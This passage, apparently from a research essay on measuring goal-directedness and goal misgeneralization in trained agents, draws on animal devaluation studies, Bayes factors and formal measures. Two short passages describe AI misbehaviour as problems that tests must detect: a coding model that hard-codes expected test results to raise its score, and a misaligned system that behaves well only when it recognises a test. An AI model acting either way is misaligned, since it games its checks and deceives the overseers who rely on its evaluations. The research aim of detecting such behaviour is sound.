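Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter starts giving it pellets in 10% of the other seconds too, ΔP falls to 0, although food still follows a press as often as before. A rat that presses to get food then has no reason to press, but one whose pressing depends only on how often food follows a press would press as much as before.

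This test is less decisive than devaluation because the rat discovers the change while it can still press. A learner that stores one value for pressing and another for waiting would gradually learn that waiting is rewarded just as well, and it could do so without representing the food.

Agents in games present another difficulty. In the strip of twenty squares, we could break the link between pressing right and reaching the right-hand end by adding a conveyor belt that carries the agent there whatever it does. But the agent loses nothing by pressing right, so it might keep pressing even if its goal is to reach the end. Rats have a reason to stop, because they get tired and have other things to do. To give the agent a reason, we would have to penalise pressing, and the agent would have to be able to see both the penalty and the belt.

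### A frozen network cannot find out

Outcome devaluation doesn't carry over directly to most trained agents. Between training and test, the rat learns that the food makes it ill. A finished CoinRun agent has frozen weights and no reward input, so it can't learn that we have changed the coin's value from 10 to −10 in the program. It will play just as it did before, and so would fail the test even if it had a goal.

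In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained networks with memory on series of *bandit* problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options that give rewards with unknown probabilities. The networks received their last action and last reward as inputs. With their weights frozen, they still learned which option was better within each new problem. When the researchers removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

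In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in sequence, with the order varying between rats. After one session in which the sequence produced sucrose, eight rats received an illness-inducing injection of lithium chloride immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the other rats, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sucrose again after the illness also reduced the first action.

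A rat may keep working for a devalued food because it hasn't yet found out how bad the food now tastes, although psychologists disagree about when tasting is necessary. Rescorla found that rats pressed less for a devalued food without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that whether rats need to taste the food depends on how close the action is to the outcome. A test of a game agent should therefore cover choices made far from the object as well as the last few steps towards it.

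The network could learn the coin's new value if we let it train again. Retraining it on whole levels with the new reward would resemble the rewarded test, because a heuristic would change too. A closer match to the rat experiment would be to place the agent right next to the coin, train it briefly with a penalty for touching it, freeze the weights again and test it from the start of a normal level. As a control, a copy of the agent would get the same training with a gem that plays no part in the level. If only the first agent stopped running to the coin, a general loss of speed or skill would be an unlikely explanation.

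Even then, training on one picture can alter a network's response to other pictures with shared features, so the agent might avoid coins at a distance without connecting the run with its outcome. The new training might also fail. Brown and Young found that when two rounds of training shared a rewarded feature, the agents came to value the second target's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. We would need to check that the agent had learned to avoid the coin when next to it.

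### Giving the agent a way to know

Three kinds of agent can take a devaluation test without any change to their weights.

An agent can be trained with an *observed variable* that sets what the outcome is worth. For example, a label on the screen could show whether the coin is currently worth 10 or −10. If the label took both values on every kind of training level, the agent could learn a separate rule for each value, such as "if the label is negative, turn left", so we should hold out some combinations of label and level for the test. In training, the negative label might appear only when the coin is within two squares. In the test, it would appear when the agent is at a distant fork, where one path leads to the coin and the other to a gem. A matched level would put the negative label on the gem, which corresponds to the free food in Adams and Dickinson's experiment.

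The second kind of agent learns within the episode, like Wang and colleagues' networks. The test must let it learn what the outcome is now worth without performing the action being tested. If the agent chooses an option, gets less reward than before and switches, it has only reacted to the smaller reward. A better test would start the agent next to the outcome, show it that the outcome is now worth nothing, and then return it to the beginning.

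The third is a *language model*, which we can tell that the outcome's value has changed. The message should state a fact about the outcome without mentioning the action, because "stop doing X" only tests obedience. Suppose a coding model has learned to write expected test results into its programs. Credibly telling it that nobody will score these tests should reduce the behaviour if the model does it to get a high score, but should make little difference if it is a habit triggered by seeing a test file. For comparison, we could tell the model in other runs that some irrelevant score won't count. We should also ask it separately whether it believed the message, since it has no reason to change if it didn't.

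None of the goal misgeneralization experiments described so far changes what a proxy is worth after training, but recent work on other kinds of agent comes closer. *EVOKE* (2026) builds 812 pairs of goals from 134 games that its agents had not seen. The two goals in a pair share the same situation, history and available actions, but no action makes progress towards both. An agent gets a pair right only if it picks a suitable action under each goal, which random choice would achieve 0.3% of the time. Picking the action that suits the *other* goal counts as a habitual error.

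The starting policy got only 19.5% of the pairs right, and more than half of its errors were habitual. Training with altered goals more than doubled its success rate. With the full method, 6.4% of decisions were habitual errors, compared with about 10.7% for an agent trained only to copy good actions. This is good evidence that the extra training made the agent's choices depend more on the goal it was given. But changing the stated goal is different from devaluing an outcome the agent already pursues, and the stated goal could also cue a different learned routine. Using unseen games makes that explanation less likely, especially if they differ greatly from the training games.

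*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes devaluation as the common way to separate goal-directed from habitual control in experiments, but its own aim is to simulate people's daily behaviour in 3D environments.

### Predicting places instead of rewards

An agent can pass a devaluation test without planning. Suppose that instead of storing how much reward tends to follow an action, it stores which states tend to follow. Researchers call this the *successor representation*. As defined in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, its entries are

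M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′), starting from s]

This is the number of times the agent can expect to be in state s′ if it starts in s and behaves as usual, with later visits discounted by γ. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′ and r(s′) is the reward in each. To see why this works, let T be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another. *Reward Bases* starts with the ordinary sum of discounted rewards, r + γTr + γ²T²r + …, and takes r outside the brackets, which gives (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r. The part in brackets is M. It depends on the agent's routes but not on the rewards, so when a reward changes, the agent can keep M and multiply it by the new r.

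From a start state, an agent can either enter a corridor that leads to a room worth 10, or take a sure 4 and stop. With γ = 0.9, its stored predictions for entering are 1 for the start, 0.9 for the corridor and 0.81 for the room. Entering is therefore worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which is more than 4, so the agent enters the corridor.

Now we put the agent directly in the room and let it learn that the room is worth only 2. An agent that stored only the 8.1 still goes in, because it hasn't been back to the start to revise that number. The agent with stored states calculates 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 and takes the 4, as does a planner.

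In a second test, the room keeps its value of 10, but we put the agent in the corridor and let it discover that the corridor is now a dead end. The agent with stored states corrects its predictions for the corridor, but its predictions for the start still include 0.81 of a visit to the room, so it enters the corridor anyway. The planner knows that the start leads to the corridor and has learned that the corridor is a dead end, so it takes the option worth 4.

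| What has changed | Stores rewards | Stores future states | Plans step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1, goes in | 8.1, goes in | 8.1, goes in |
| Room now worth 2 | 8.1, goes in | 1.62, takes the 4 | 1.62, takes the 4 |
| Corridor now a dead end | 8.1, goes in | 8.1, goes in | 0, takes the 4 |

The agent with stored states falls somewhere between "proxy goal" and "heuristic". Its choice depends on what the room is worth, which a rule from cues to actions would ignore. But it doesn't adjust to a changed route until it has travelled that route again from the start. A frozen network could behave the same way if the picture it received showed the room's current worth, since it would only have to multiply that number by a prediction fixed in its weights. An agent that passes a devaluation test should therefore be tested on a changed route too.

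In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues used this difference to study people. In their first experiment, 58 participants watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward, and said which starting picture they preferred. They then saw the sequences again from the middle picture onwards. In some games the rewards had swapped places, and in others the middle pictures led to the opposite last pictures. Either change made the other starting picture the better one, but participants had to work this out because they didn't see the starting pictures again until the final question.

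Participants changed their preference more after a swap of rewards than after a swap of links. But they still changed it much more after a swap of links than in control games with no change, so they can't have relied on stored future states alone. They also took longer to answer after a swap of links. A mixture of stored predictions and planning fitted the results well.

People may be slower to learn about links than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a planner with this weakness, using a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links. Momennejad and colleagues addressed the possibility in a second experiment, in which participants moved through the rooms of a castle. One condition changed only the size of a reward, which made a different *choice* best in a middle room. Stored predictions about where the first choice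 leads would then be out of date, even though there were no new links to learn. Participants did about as badly as when the links changed. Their odds of switching their first choice were roughly twice as high after an ordinary change in rewards as in either of these conditions.

### Habits that look like planning

Devaluation produces only a few informative choices per animal, so researchers often use the *two-step task*, which produces hundreds. In the original version, from *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, a person first chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b otherwise, and B does the reverse. In either state, the person makes a second choice that may earn money.

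The informative trials are those in which the person chooses A, reaches b by a rare transition, and gets a reward. A learner that strengthens whatever action came before the reward will choose A again. A planner will switch to B, because b now seems a good place to be and B usually leads there. In general, reward makes a simple learner more likely to repeat its first choice after either kind of transition. It makes a planner more likely to repeat its first choice after a common transition and less likely after a rare one. People's choices show signs of both patterns.

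In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated agents whose workings they knew and found that agents that don't plan can show the same pattern as a planner. Planning gave almost no advantage in the original task, where the planner and a simple learner were both rewarded on about 56% of trials, so the researchers made the transitions and rewards more predictable. This raised the planner's success rate to 65% and the simple learner's to 59%, but it also made the simple learner's choices look partly planned.

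The false signature arose from the simple learner's preferences before each trial. An action it strongly prefers is usually the correct one, and correct choices produce more rewards after common transitions and more failures after rare ones. The learner tends to repeat its choice after such trials because it already preferred that action. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice was correct removed the false signature.

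Two other agents show the planner's pattern even with the corrected analysis, though neither looks ahead to where its action will lead. One uses the last reward as a cue. It learns to choose A after a reward in a or a failure in b, and B in the other two cases. The other keeps a running estimate of which state is the good one, and has a fixed rule for which action to take in each case.

Akam and colleagues could identify the cue-follower by measuring the effect of earlier trials, because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas earlier ones also influence a planner. The agent with the running estimate looked much like a planner on this measure too, and earned about as much reward. The researchers could distinguish this agent from a planner only by fitting a model of each to the choices and comparing the fits.

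This matters for a result from Wang and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network, which has memory, on a two-step task using a standard actor-critic method with no planner. With its weights frozen, the network's choices perfectly fit the pattern expected of a planner. Without the reward input, it performed at chance. They concluded that a network can learn a procedure very different from the algorithm that trained it, but cautioned, citing Akam and colleagues, that the pattern has other interpretations.

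Their task makes the running-estimate explanation quite plausible. In each episode, one of the second states gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the transition probabilities never changed, so the network only had to find out which state was good. Starting from even odds, a single reward in a state raises the probability that it is the good one to 90%. Training could then have given the network a fixed rule for choosing an action, so it would never need to predict where that action leads. Akam and colleagues' simple learner also showed the false signature when the reward probabilities stayed fixed at 80% and 20%, so the basic analysis may be unreliable here too.

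One remedy is to change the transitions. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a version of the task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. Over the long run, a reward in a given state then no longer indicates which action to choose next, but an agent that tracks where the actions lead can still plan.

For a trained network, the reversals should appear only in the test. If they were part of training, a network with memory could keep a running estimate of the transitions too and learn a fixed response to each of the four combinations. In Wang and colleagues' task, the correct choice is rewarded with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. This would fall to 0.30 if the transitions reversed and the network kept its old rule. A network that recovered after seeing a few of the new transitions would have done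 something the fixed rule can't. Failure to recover would be harder to interpret, because the network could be planning with transition probabilities that training had fixed in its weights.

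## Turning behaviour into a verdict

Two hypotheses about an agent give different probabilities to what it does in a test. The ratio of these probabilities is the *Bayes factor*, which measures how strongly the result supports one hypothesis over the other:

odds after the test = odds before × P(actions | goal) / P(actions | heuristic)

### A path of four moves

On the strip with a high wall at square twelve and a tunnel entrance at square nine, we place the agent at square eleven, next to the wall. It has four actions: left, right, jump and down, which enters the tunnel. In one model, the agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end, and in the other, it follows the rule "press right, jump at obstacles". We assume that in both models the agent takes the predicted action 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time.

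The agent jumps at the wall once, walks left twice and enters the tunnel.

| Move | Goal | Heuristic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the wall | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1/17 |
| Left from square eleven | 0.85 | 0.05 | 17 |
| Left from square ten | 0.85 | 0.05 | 17 |
| Down at square nine | 0.85 | 0.05 | 17 |
| Whole path | 0.0307 | 0.000106 | 289 |

If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the goal now has a probability of 289/290, or 99.7%. The jump counted against it, but the next three moves more than made up for that. When the agent comes out of the tunnel and runs on to the end, both models predict every step, so each step has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing. (The information formula gives ordinary training levels 0 bits for the same reason.)

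The 85% is an assumption that we should check. We can estimate the heuristic's noise from ordinary levels, but the goal model's figure should reflect how well the agent can use tunnels. Researchers can measure that skill separately, as Everitt and colleagues did for block-building. The calculation also treats slips as independent. An agent that backs away after a failed jump might go left twice for a single reason, and the factor would then overstate the evidence.

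The factor of 289 also applies only to this pair of models. The rule "if there is a wall ahead, go into the tunnel" predicts the same moves as the goal, so the Bayes factor between those two is 1.

### Agents and devices

Researchers often have no particular goal or rule in mind. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, deal with this by averaging over many of each. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by a function that it optimises. The *device mixture* M_d is the average probability that all the devices give to the observed path, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. The *agent mixture* M_g is the same average over goals. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start,

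P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each goal is to reach one of the balloons, and the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and another action with probability ε. Because ε is unknown, the method averages over all its values from 0 to 1. A device takes as input the kind of square in front of it and its own last move, and a table gives its action for each combination.

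Orseau and colleagues report −ln of each mixture's probability, so a lower score means a higher probability, and a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent mixture scored 11.3 and the device mixture 18.2. When it ran in circles, the agent mixture scored 37.5 and the device mixture 18.0, and when it turned at every wall, they scored 45.6 and 20.1. The method can therefore identify a heuristic that is simple to express in the devices' tables. It also allows for clumsiness, since a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

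The verdict also depends on what the researchers allow a goal to be. One path headed for the magenta balloon and then switched to the green one. The device mixture scored 64.5 on this path. The agent mixture scored 92.1 when it allowed only one goal per path, so the path counted as a device's, but 30.3 when it allowed occasional switches, so the path counted as an agent's.

In Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization, the policy's paths must be more probable, on average, under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The paths they constructed to test this, in a 20 × 20 grid, scored as follows:

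| Path | Agent mixture (−ln) | Device mixture (−ln) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the misgeneralizing policy's path is about e^15.9, or 8 million, times as probable under the agent mixture. In the third row, the device mixture wins. (The rounded scores would give a probability of 0.047 instead of 0.0674, but a difference of 2.6 before rounding would explain this.)

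These results show that the method can distinguish a shortest route from random wandering. Langosco and colleagues generated the capability failure by moving in random directions for 50 steps, or until the path crossed the familiar route, which it then followed. Guessing among four actions would score 50 × ln 4 = 69.3 on 50 random moves, so the device mixture, which scored 69, probably predicted little better than chance. In Orseau and colleagues' random example of 100 moves, guessing would score 138.6, which is lower and therefore better than both the device mixture (141.6) and the agent mixture (144.1). Yet the method assigns a 92% probability to a device. Including a third model that only guesses would have shown that neither explanation predicted the moves well.

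None of the four kinds of path came from a competent heuristic, so the table can't show whether the method would detect one, which is the question for CoinRun.

### Adding the missing rule

There is a reason to doubt that it would. The method supplies a map for the goals in the grid and works out the shortest routes for them. The devices detect only what kind of square they are facing, and all their possible tables have equal weight. If a table has an entry for each combination of four kinds of square and four possible previous moves, there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible tables. One of them produces a device that keeps going up or right and switches between the two when it meets a wall. We can state that rule in a few words, but its table gets no more weight than a table of arbitrary moves. Each goal gets about 1/400 of the weight on the agent side.

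The handicap is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because tables that differ only in situations that never arise predict the same path, but it can still determine the result.

**This is a hand-worked illustration, not a published result.** A corridor without branches leads to the upper right corner of a 20 × 20 grid in ten straight stretches of three squares, alternately up and right. During training, the cheese was in that corner. In the test, the cheese is behind the agent's starting square, but the agent still walks to the corner in 30 moves. The goal of reaching the corner predicts every move, but so does the rule "go up or right, whichever is free", because only one of those directions is ever free.

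A model that predicts all 30 moves gives the path a probability of 1/31, averaged over the noise ε. The corner has 1/400 of the weight on the agent side, so the agent mixture gives the path a probability of about 1/400 × 1/31, or 1 in 12,400. Other squares add about 1%. For the devices, we use Orseau and colleagues' formula, in which a table entry that the path uses T times, always with the same action, contributes a factor of 6/((T+1)(T+2)(T+3)). The path uses four entries 11, 10, 5 and 4 times, so its probability under the devices is 1 in 204 million.

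We then give the "up or right" rule 10% of the weight on the device side.

| Device side | Devices' probability of the path | Goals' probability of the path | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic tables only | 1 in 204 million | 1 in 12,400 | 0.9999 |
| 10% of the weight on "up or right" | 1 in 310 | 1 in 12,400 | 0.024 |

The verdict reverses although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The goal and the rule fit the path equally well, so the 40 to 1 odds in favour of the rule are only the ratio of their weights, 1/10 to 1/400. If the rule had a weight of 1/400, the result would be 50%. It would also be 50% if we gave the corner 10% of the weight on the agent side, which we could justify by saying that the corner where the cheese always used to be is a more natural goal than a random square.

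A second path can separate the goal from the rule, which no adjustment of the weights can do. Suppose the agent walks another corridor of 30 moves to the same corner, and six of the moves lead down. Across both paths, the goal predicts all 60 moves and the rule at most 54. For each move the rule gets wrong, there were three possible moves it didn't predict, so averaging over the noise rate gives a Bayes factor of at least 3⁶ × C(60, 6), or about 36 billion, in favour of the goal. This easily outweighs the earlier 40 to 1. But the rule "follow the corridor" also predicts all 60 moves, and excluding it would require a corridor with forks.

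Orseau and colleagues suggest weights that are more principled, at least in theory. Each device gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so a 10-bit rule gets a weight of about 1/1000. But the length depends on the programming language. This scheme also blurs the distinction between agents and devices, because a planner is a program too, so any agent also counts as a device whose description is longer only by the length of the planning routine. Taking computing time into account would prevent this, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the method doesn't count the time agents need for planning. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for long descriptions of goals, which counteracts the bias but has no deeper justification.

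A more basic difficulty is that "agent" here means that describing the system by a goal is shorter than describing its mechanism. Orseau and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the game of Go, can be entirely reactive and still count as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is on the borderline because the two descriptions are about equally long. We can't tell from either result whether the system would find new means if the old ones stopped working.

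Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, comparing a few named goals with a few named rules would be more practical.

### Scoring a policy against a utility function

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that needs no list of devices. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* measures how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it optimises a given *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome.

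An agent may pursue an outcome without being very good at it, so the measure considers every level of competence. For each level, it takes the most random policy that does that well, which avoids assuming anything more about the agent. For a single decision, this policy chooses action d in situation s with probability

p_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where the sum runs over all available actions d′ and β sets the competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. The score is

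MEG = max over β of E[ln p_β(d | s) − ln(1/number of actions)]

The score measures how much better the best-fitting policy of this kind predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does. The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the scores for each decision, and E[U | d, s] also depends on later choices.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse between two squares, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 of going towards the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.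 A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative.

If we don't know what the system might be pursuing, we can calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. MacDermott and colleagues calculated both this highest score and the score for the actual reward in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top, a goal in the top right corner and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. Both scores fell as they made the policy more random. They then enlarged the goal region from one square to four and tested policies that were optimal for each size. The score for the actual reward fell, because there are more ways to reach an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The highest score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of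 reaching just those squares fitted its behaviour well.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. The comparison is therefore with random behaviour, not with a heuristic. Take three mice. The first has the goal of getting the cheese, the second turns towards the smell of cheese, and the third always goes right. We calculate each score from what the mouse does in one kind of environment:

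| Environment and utility | Pursues the cheese | Turns towards the smell | Always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese always on the right, utility for cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cheese on either side, utility for cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cheese on either side, utility for being on the right | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Moving the cheese separates the third mouse from the others, so the measure can identify the controlling feature. The first two mice act identically here, and the measure depends only on actions, so it can't separate them. A high score means that a utility function predicts the behaviour well, but the system may not represent that function. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), such a measure certifies that behaviour is close to maximising some function, not that a particular function is the agent's own.

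The measure also depends on which variables the utility function may refer to. MacDermott and colleagues note that if it can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, even one that always presses right. For this reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. An agent can also get a misleadingly low score if the utility function leaves out a variable the agent pursues.

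They also show that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate condition, it scores at least as high for the condition as for the outcome. For example, if a mouse can get cheese only by standing on a certain square at the third step, a mouse that wants the cheese will seem to want that square at least as much. A high score for a proxy therefore doesn't show that the agent pursues it for its own sake. Devaluing the cheese could show whether it does, since a mouse that only wanted the cheese would lose interest in the square.

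We can adapt the score to the question of proxy goals and heuristics by replacing the random policy with the rival rule. The result,

E[ln p_goal(d | s) − ln p_rule(d | s)]

is the average logarithm of the Bayes factor per decision. For the two mice that go to the cheese, it is 0 however long we watch them on these levels. If we block the direct way and leave a detour open, it can become large.

### From one environment to another

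Behaviour in one environment may tell us little about behaviour in another, even if we know that the agent has a goal and what the goal is. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how little. They make four main assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
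- In the training environment, the model correctly predicts the effects of every action. They call such an agent *grounded*.
- Observers see the situations, the agent's decisions and the resulting utility.
- The agent has tried every action often enough for observers to estimate its effects.

In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make as many patients as possible healthy. Of the patients it was trained on, 40% have good blood pressure. Treatment A cures all of these patients and B cures half of them, which is 40% and 20% of all patients respectively. Among the remaining 60% of patients, the treatments do equally well.

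Now every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. For the 40% who already had it, nothing changes, and A is ahead by 0.2. But nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment with good blood pressure. A might cure all of them and B none, or the reverse. A's overall advantage, as the system evaluates it, could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Both extremes are consistent with the observations, so we can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

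In a simple case like this, we can rule out a choice only if its known disadvantage is larger than the share of cases for which we have no information. Here B's disadvantage is 0.2 and that share is 0.6, so we can't rule it out. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range. If the agent knows that something has changed but nobody has told it how, we can't use its past behaviour to rule out any choice.

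The range gets wider if the agent has learned a proxy. If the agent values its own idea of health, and we know only that this agrees with the real measure in at least 90% of the cases where the measure indicates health, A's advantage could be as low as −0.64. If we know nothing about how the proxy relates to the measure, it could be as low as −1, and the observations give us no information about the choice.

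These bounds apply only to prediction from past behaviour, so they aren't a reason to avoid testing the agent in the new environment, but they do affect how we interpret the test. An agent that ignores the tunnel may still have the goal of reaching the right-hand end but believe that tunnels lead nowhere. The goal model can give such an agent a low probability of ignoring the tunnel only if it includes an assumption about what the agent believes. Letting the agent practise with tunnels on unrelated levels makes this assumption more likely to be true. Without that practice, the test may be evidence only against a particular combination of goal and belief, and not against the goal itself.

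Because the bounds assume that the agent has a goal, they also don't help to decide whether it has one. An agent that follows a heuristic can act outside the predicted range, which would be evidence against the assumptions as a whole but not against any one of them in particular.

### The observer's choices

Each method so far requires someone to choose the candidate goals, the rival rules, their weights or the variables to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such choices prevent anyone from measuring goal-directedness objectively. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame.

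Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern the measure of MacDermott and colleagues. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way for the mouse to pursue cheese as any other. The measure gives the mouse a score of 0, but they object that 0 is then also the highest possible score. If the mouse instead wants to fall into a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes, its goal-directedness depends on how we model its choices. These cases are less troubling for an experimenter because neither grid contains a choice that affects the outcome. Neither can therefore test whether the mouse wants that outcome, and we would use a different grid.

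Their point that one can always add another condition to a goal is harder to answer. We can also redescribe any finite set of actions as a list of rules, so we can nearly always find a description that fits after the fact.

It is much harder to find a rule that predicts an agent's behaviour in advance than one that fits it afterwards. Two researchers who disagree about an agent can fix their models and the test levels before the run, as described earlier, and then compare how much probability each model assigned to what the agent did. Both may have chosen their models for subjective reasons, but neither can influence which model predicts better. A rule that someone writes after seeing the results gets no credit for fitting them, though its author can test it in the next round.

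Prior opinion also matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose one researcher gives the goal a probability of 99% and the other 1%. A result with a Bayes factor of 289, like the path through the tunnel, raises the sceptic's probability to 74%. A second, different level with the same factor raises it to 99.9%. Orseau and colleagues use a general form of this argument. A mixture that gives some model a weight w does at most ln(1/w) worse than that model, however long the path is. For a weight of 1%, this is 4.6, which is less than the 5.7 (ln 289) that the path through the tunnel provides.

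*The Veto Variable* answers the objection similarly, by saying that a measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. An explicit interpretation can still be arbitrary, but the comparison on new tests gives people with different interpretations a reason to agree. Rajcic and Søgaard allow for this, since they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

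A verdict must include the models compared and the range of tests. For example, any observer can check the claim that "the goal of reaching the right-hand end predicts this agent's behaviour better than these three rules, on levels with walls, tunnels and ladders". "This agent has a goal" omits the models and tests that the claim depends on. If two models make the same predictions on every test in the range, those tests can't distinguish between them.

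Such a tie could matter a lot in practice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that a system with a misaligned goal could behave as its designers want when this serves the goal. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it will do the same in those tests as a system with the intended goal, and the Bayes factor between the two will be 1 on each of them.

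## Evidence from inside the network

Behavioural tests can never rule out that a system is using a table that lists every situation in the tests with the action a goal-pursuing agent would take. The philosopher Ned Block made this argument about conversation in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could say within a fixed time and looks up each reply. It would converse as well as a person, so Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

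The same goes for agents in games. If an agent passes 50 levels with walls, tunnels and ladders in 30 steps each, a table with 1,500 entries would have passed them too. Keeping the levels secret until the test requires a larger table, because it must then cover every level the researchers might choose.

The number of possible mazes makes a literal lookup table implausible. A grid of five rows of five rooms allows 557,568,000 different mazes without loops. The maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied has 3.5 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they hold 112 million bits, which is less than one bit per maze. The table would also need entries for every position of the mouse and the cheese. A network that solves new mazes must therefore use something more compact, but that could still be a heuristic, such as keeping the wall on one side.

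### What competence implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) offer a more general argument against simple rules. They prove that if an agent succeeds at enough multi-step goals, we can recover a model of its environment from its choices. The model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

The method gives the agent goals that resemble bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time and the agent will pull it ten times. We ask the agent either to press a red button and then have the door open at most r times, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than r times. A perfectly competent agent chooses the likelier option. For r = 6 it presses blue, because the chance of at most six openings is only 35%. For r = 7 it presses red, because the chance of at most seven is 62%. An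 observer can work out from this switch alone that the lever opens the door between about 65% and 74% of the time.

Real agents make mistakes, which blurs the estimate, while longer goals sharpen it. Suppose the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal with up to n steps in sequence. The error in a recovered probability P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

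For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.25 if n is 10 and 0.075 if n is 100.

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and has fixed rules, that the agent observes it completely and can get from any state to any other, and that the agent receives its goal as an input. The CoinRun agent receives only a picture, so we can't offer it bets and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that only have to bring about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

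The competence condition seems to matter less in practice. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. Its accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem rules out wide competence from a handful of rules like "press right", because such rules contain too little information about what actions bring about. It doesn't rule out Block's table. The theorem depends only on which action the agent takes for each goal and history, so we could recover the same model from a table with the same entries. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning.

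Few agents are competent at everything, however. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent without memory will fall short of any fixed standard on some goal, if goals can be long enough. They therefore replace the condition with one that covers a single transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on one particular probability, the error in that probability is at most

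1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With the same P and δ as before and n = 100, this is 0.037, about half the earlier figure. Lu and colleagues show that, for goals at which the agent does badly, we can construct a false model of the environment in which the same actions would be good. The recovered model may therefore be accurate in some places and wrong in others.

In their experiments, the recovered probabilities were much more accurate for transitions that met the condition. This result follows partly from the method, which selects transitions by comparing the agent's choices with the true probability.

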